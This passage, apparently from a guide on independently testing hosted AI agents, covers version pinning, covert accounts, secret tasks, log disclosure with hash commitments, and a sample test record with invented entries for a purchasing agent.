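Pinning the experimental version would have made its high score repeatable, but the score still would not have applied to the released model. Testers can avoid this problem by checking that the version they test has the same identifier as the one customers use. They can also buy ordinary accounts without telling the vendor, which makes it harder for the vendor to give them special treatment.

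Keeping tasks secret also makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme to grade models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. With a hosted agent, however, the tasks pass through the vendor's servers during the first test and may not stay secret. A tester who plans to test the agent again should keep some tasks unused.

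Full logs may expose customers' data, the vendor's hidden instructions, the answers to secret tasks or a working attack. Palia and colleagues suggest publishing the methods, versions, totals and exclusions and letting authorised reviewers see the sensitive material. The tester should say what is missing and how that limits outside scrutiny.

The agreement between tester and vendor can cover notes and records from the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists possible terms, including limits on copies kept elsewhere and rules for placing notes in escrow with a third party. It also warns that too much developer control over notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. A tester can guard against later edits by publishing a hash of the complete logs on the day of the test. Anyone who later receives the logs can check them against the hash.

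Withholding all transcripts would hide some agent failures. In customer-service tests, Princeton University researchers found from transcripts that the agents' most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores alone did not reveal.

### A model test record

This record describes the first test in the worked example, and its details are invented. If a tester can't fill in a row, writing "unknown" or "withheld" and giving the reason is better than leaving the row out.

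| Item | Example entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "At most 1% of purchases without permission", from the vendor's website, copy saved March 2, 2026 | The vendor may later change the wording |
| Rule set in advance | 200 trials; six or more failures count against the claim | The tester can't choose a convenient threshold afterwards |
| Access | Vendor's website; six ordinary paid accounts, bought without telling the vendor | API results or special access may differ |
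| Versions | Agent 4.2, with the same signed identifier on all runs; model name saved from each response | Another tester can request the same configuration |
| Settings and safeguards | All defaults; effort shown as medium; filters on, version unknown | Defaults and filters can change under the same product name |
| Region and language | Netherlands; Dutch home connections; prompts in English | Scores may differ elsewhere |
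| Dates | March 9 to 13, 2026; start and end time of every run in UTC | Anyone can split the results if a change comes to light |
| Tasks | One purchase at each shop, drawn at random from a saved list of ordinary shops | The failure rate applies to a known group of shops |
| Environment | Copies of the checkout pages; a fixed reference agent run at 50 of the shops | A change at the shops could look like a change in the agent |
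| Outcome check | Card statement for every purchase; grading script 1.3 | The agent's own report may be wrong |
| Runs counted | 207 started; seven excluded because the shop was offline; none repeated | Selective exclusions could change the result |
| Reroutes and refusals | Three runs switched models after a filter notice; all three kept in the total, none a failure | These runs used a different model |
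| Result | Six failures in 200, or 3.0%; 95% interval 1.1% to 6.4% | Readers can see the uncertainty |
| Conclusion | Contradicts the claim for version 4.2; no conclusion about other versions | The finding does not extend to untested versions |
| Logs | Hash published March 14; card details removed; full logs open to authorised reviewers | Reviewers can check the count and detect later edits |
| Vendor's response | No changes listed for March 9 to 13; results sent March 16; reply received March 20 | A dispute may turn on what the vendor knew and when |
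| Retest | After a new agent version, a new model name or a shift in canary answers, and by June 1 at the latest | The result gets less reliable as the product changes |
| Later entries | June 8: vendor says version 4.3 fixes the fault; retest finds one failure in 200; version 4.2 open to testers until September 30 | The old result stays on record beside the new one |
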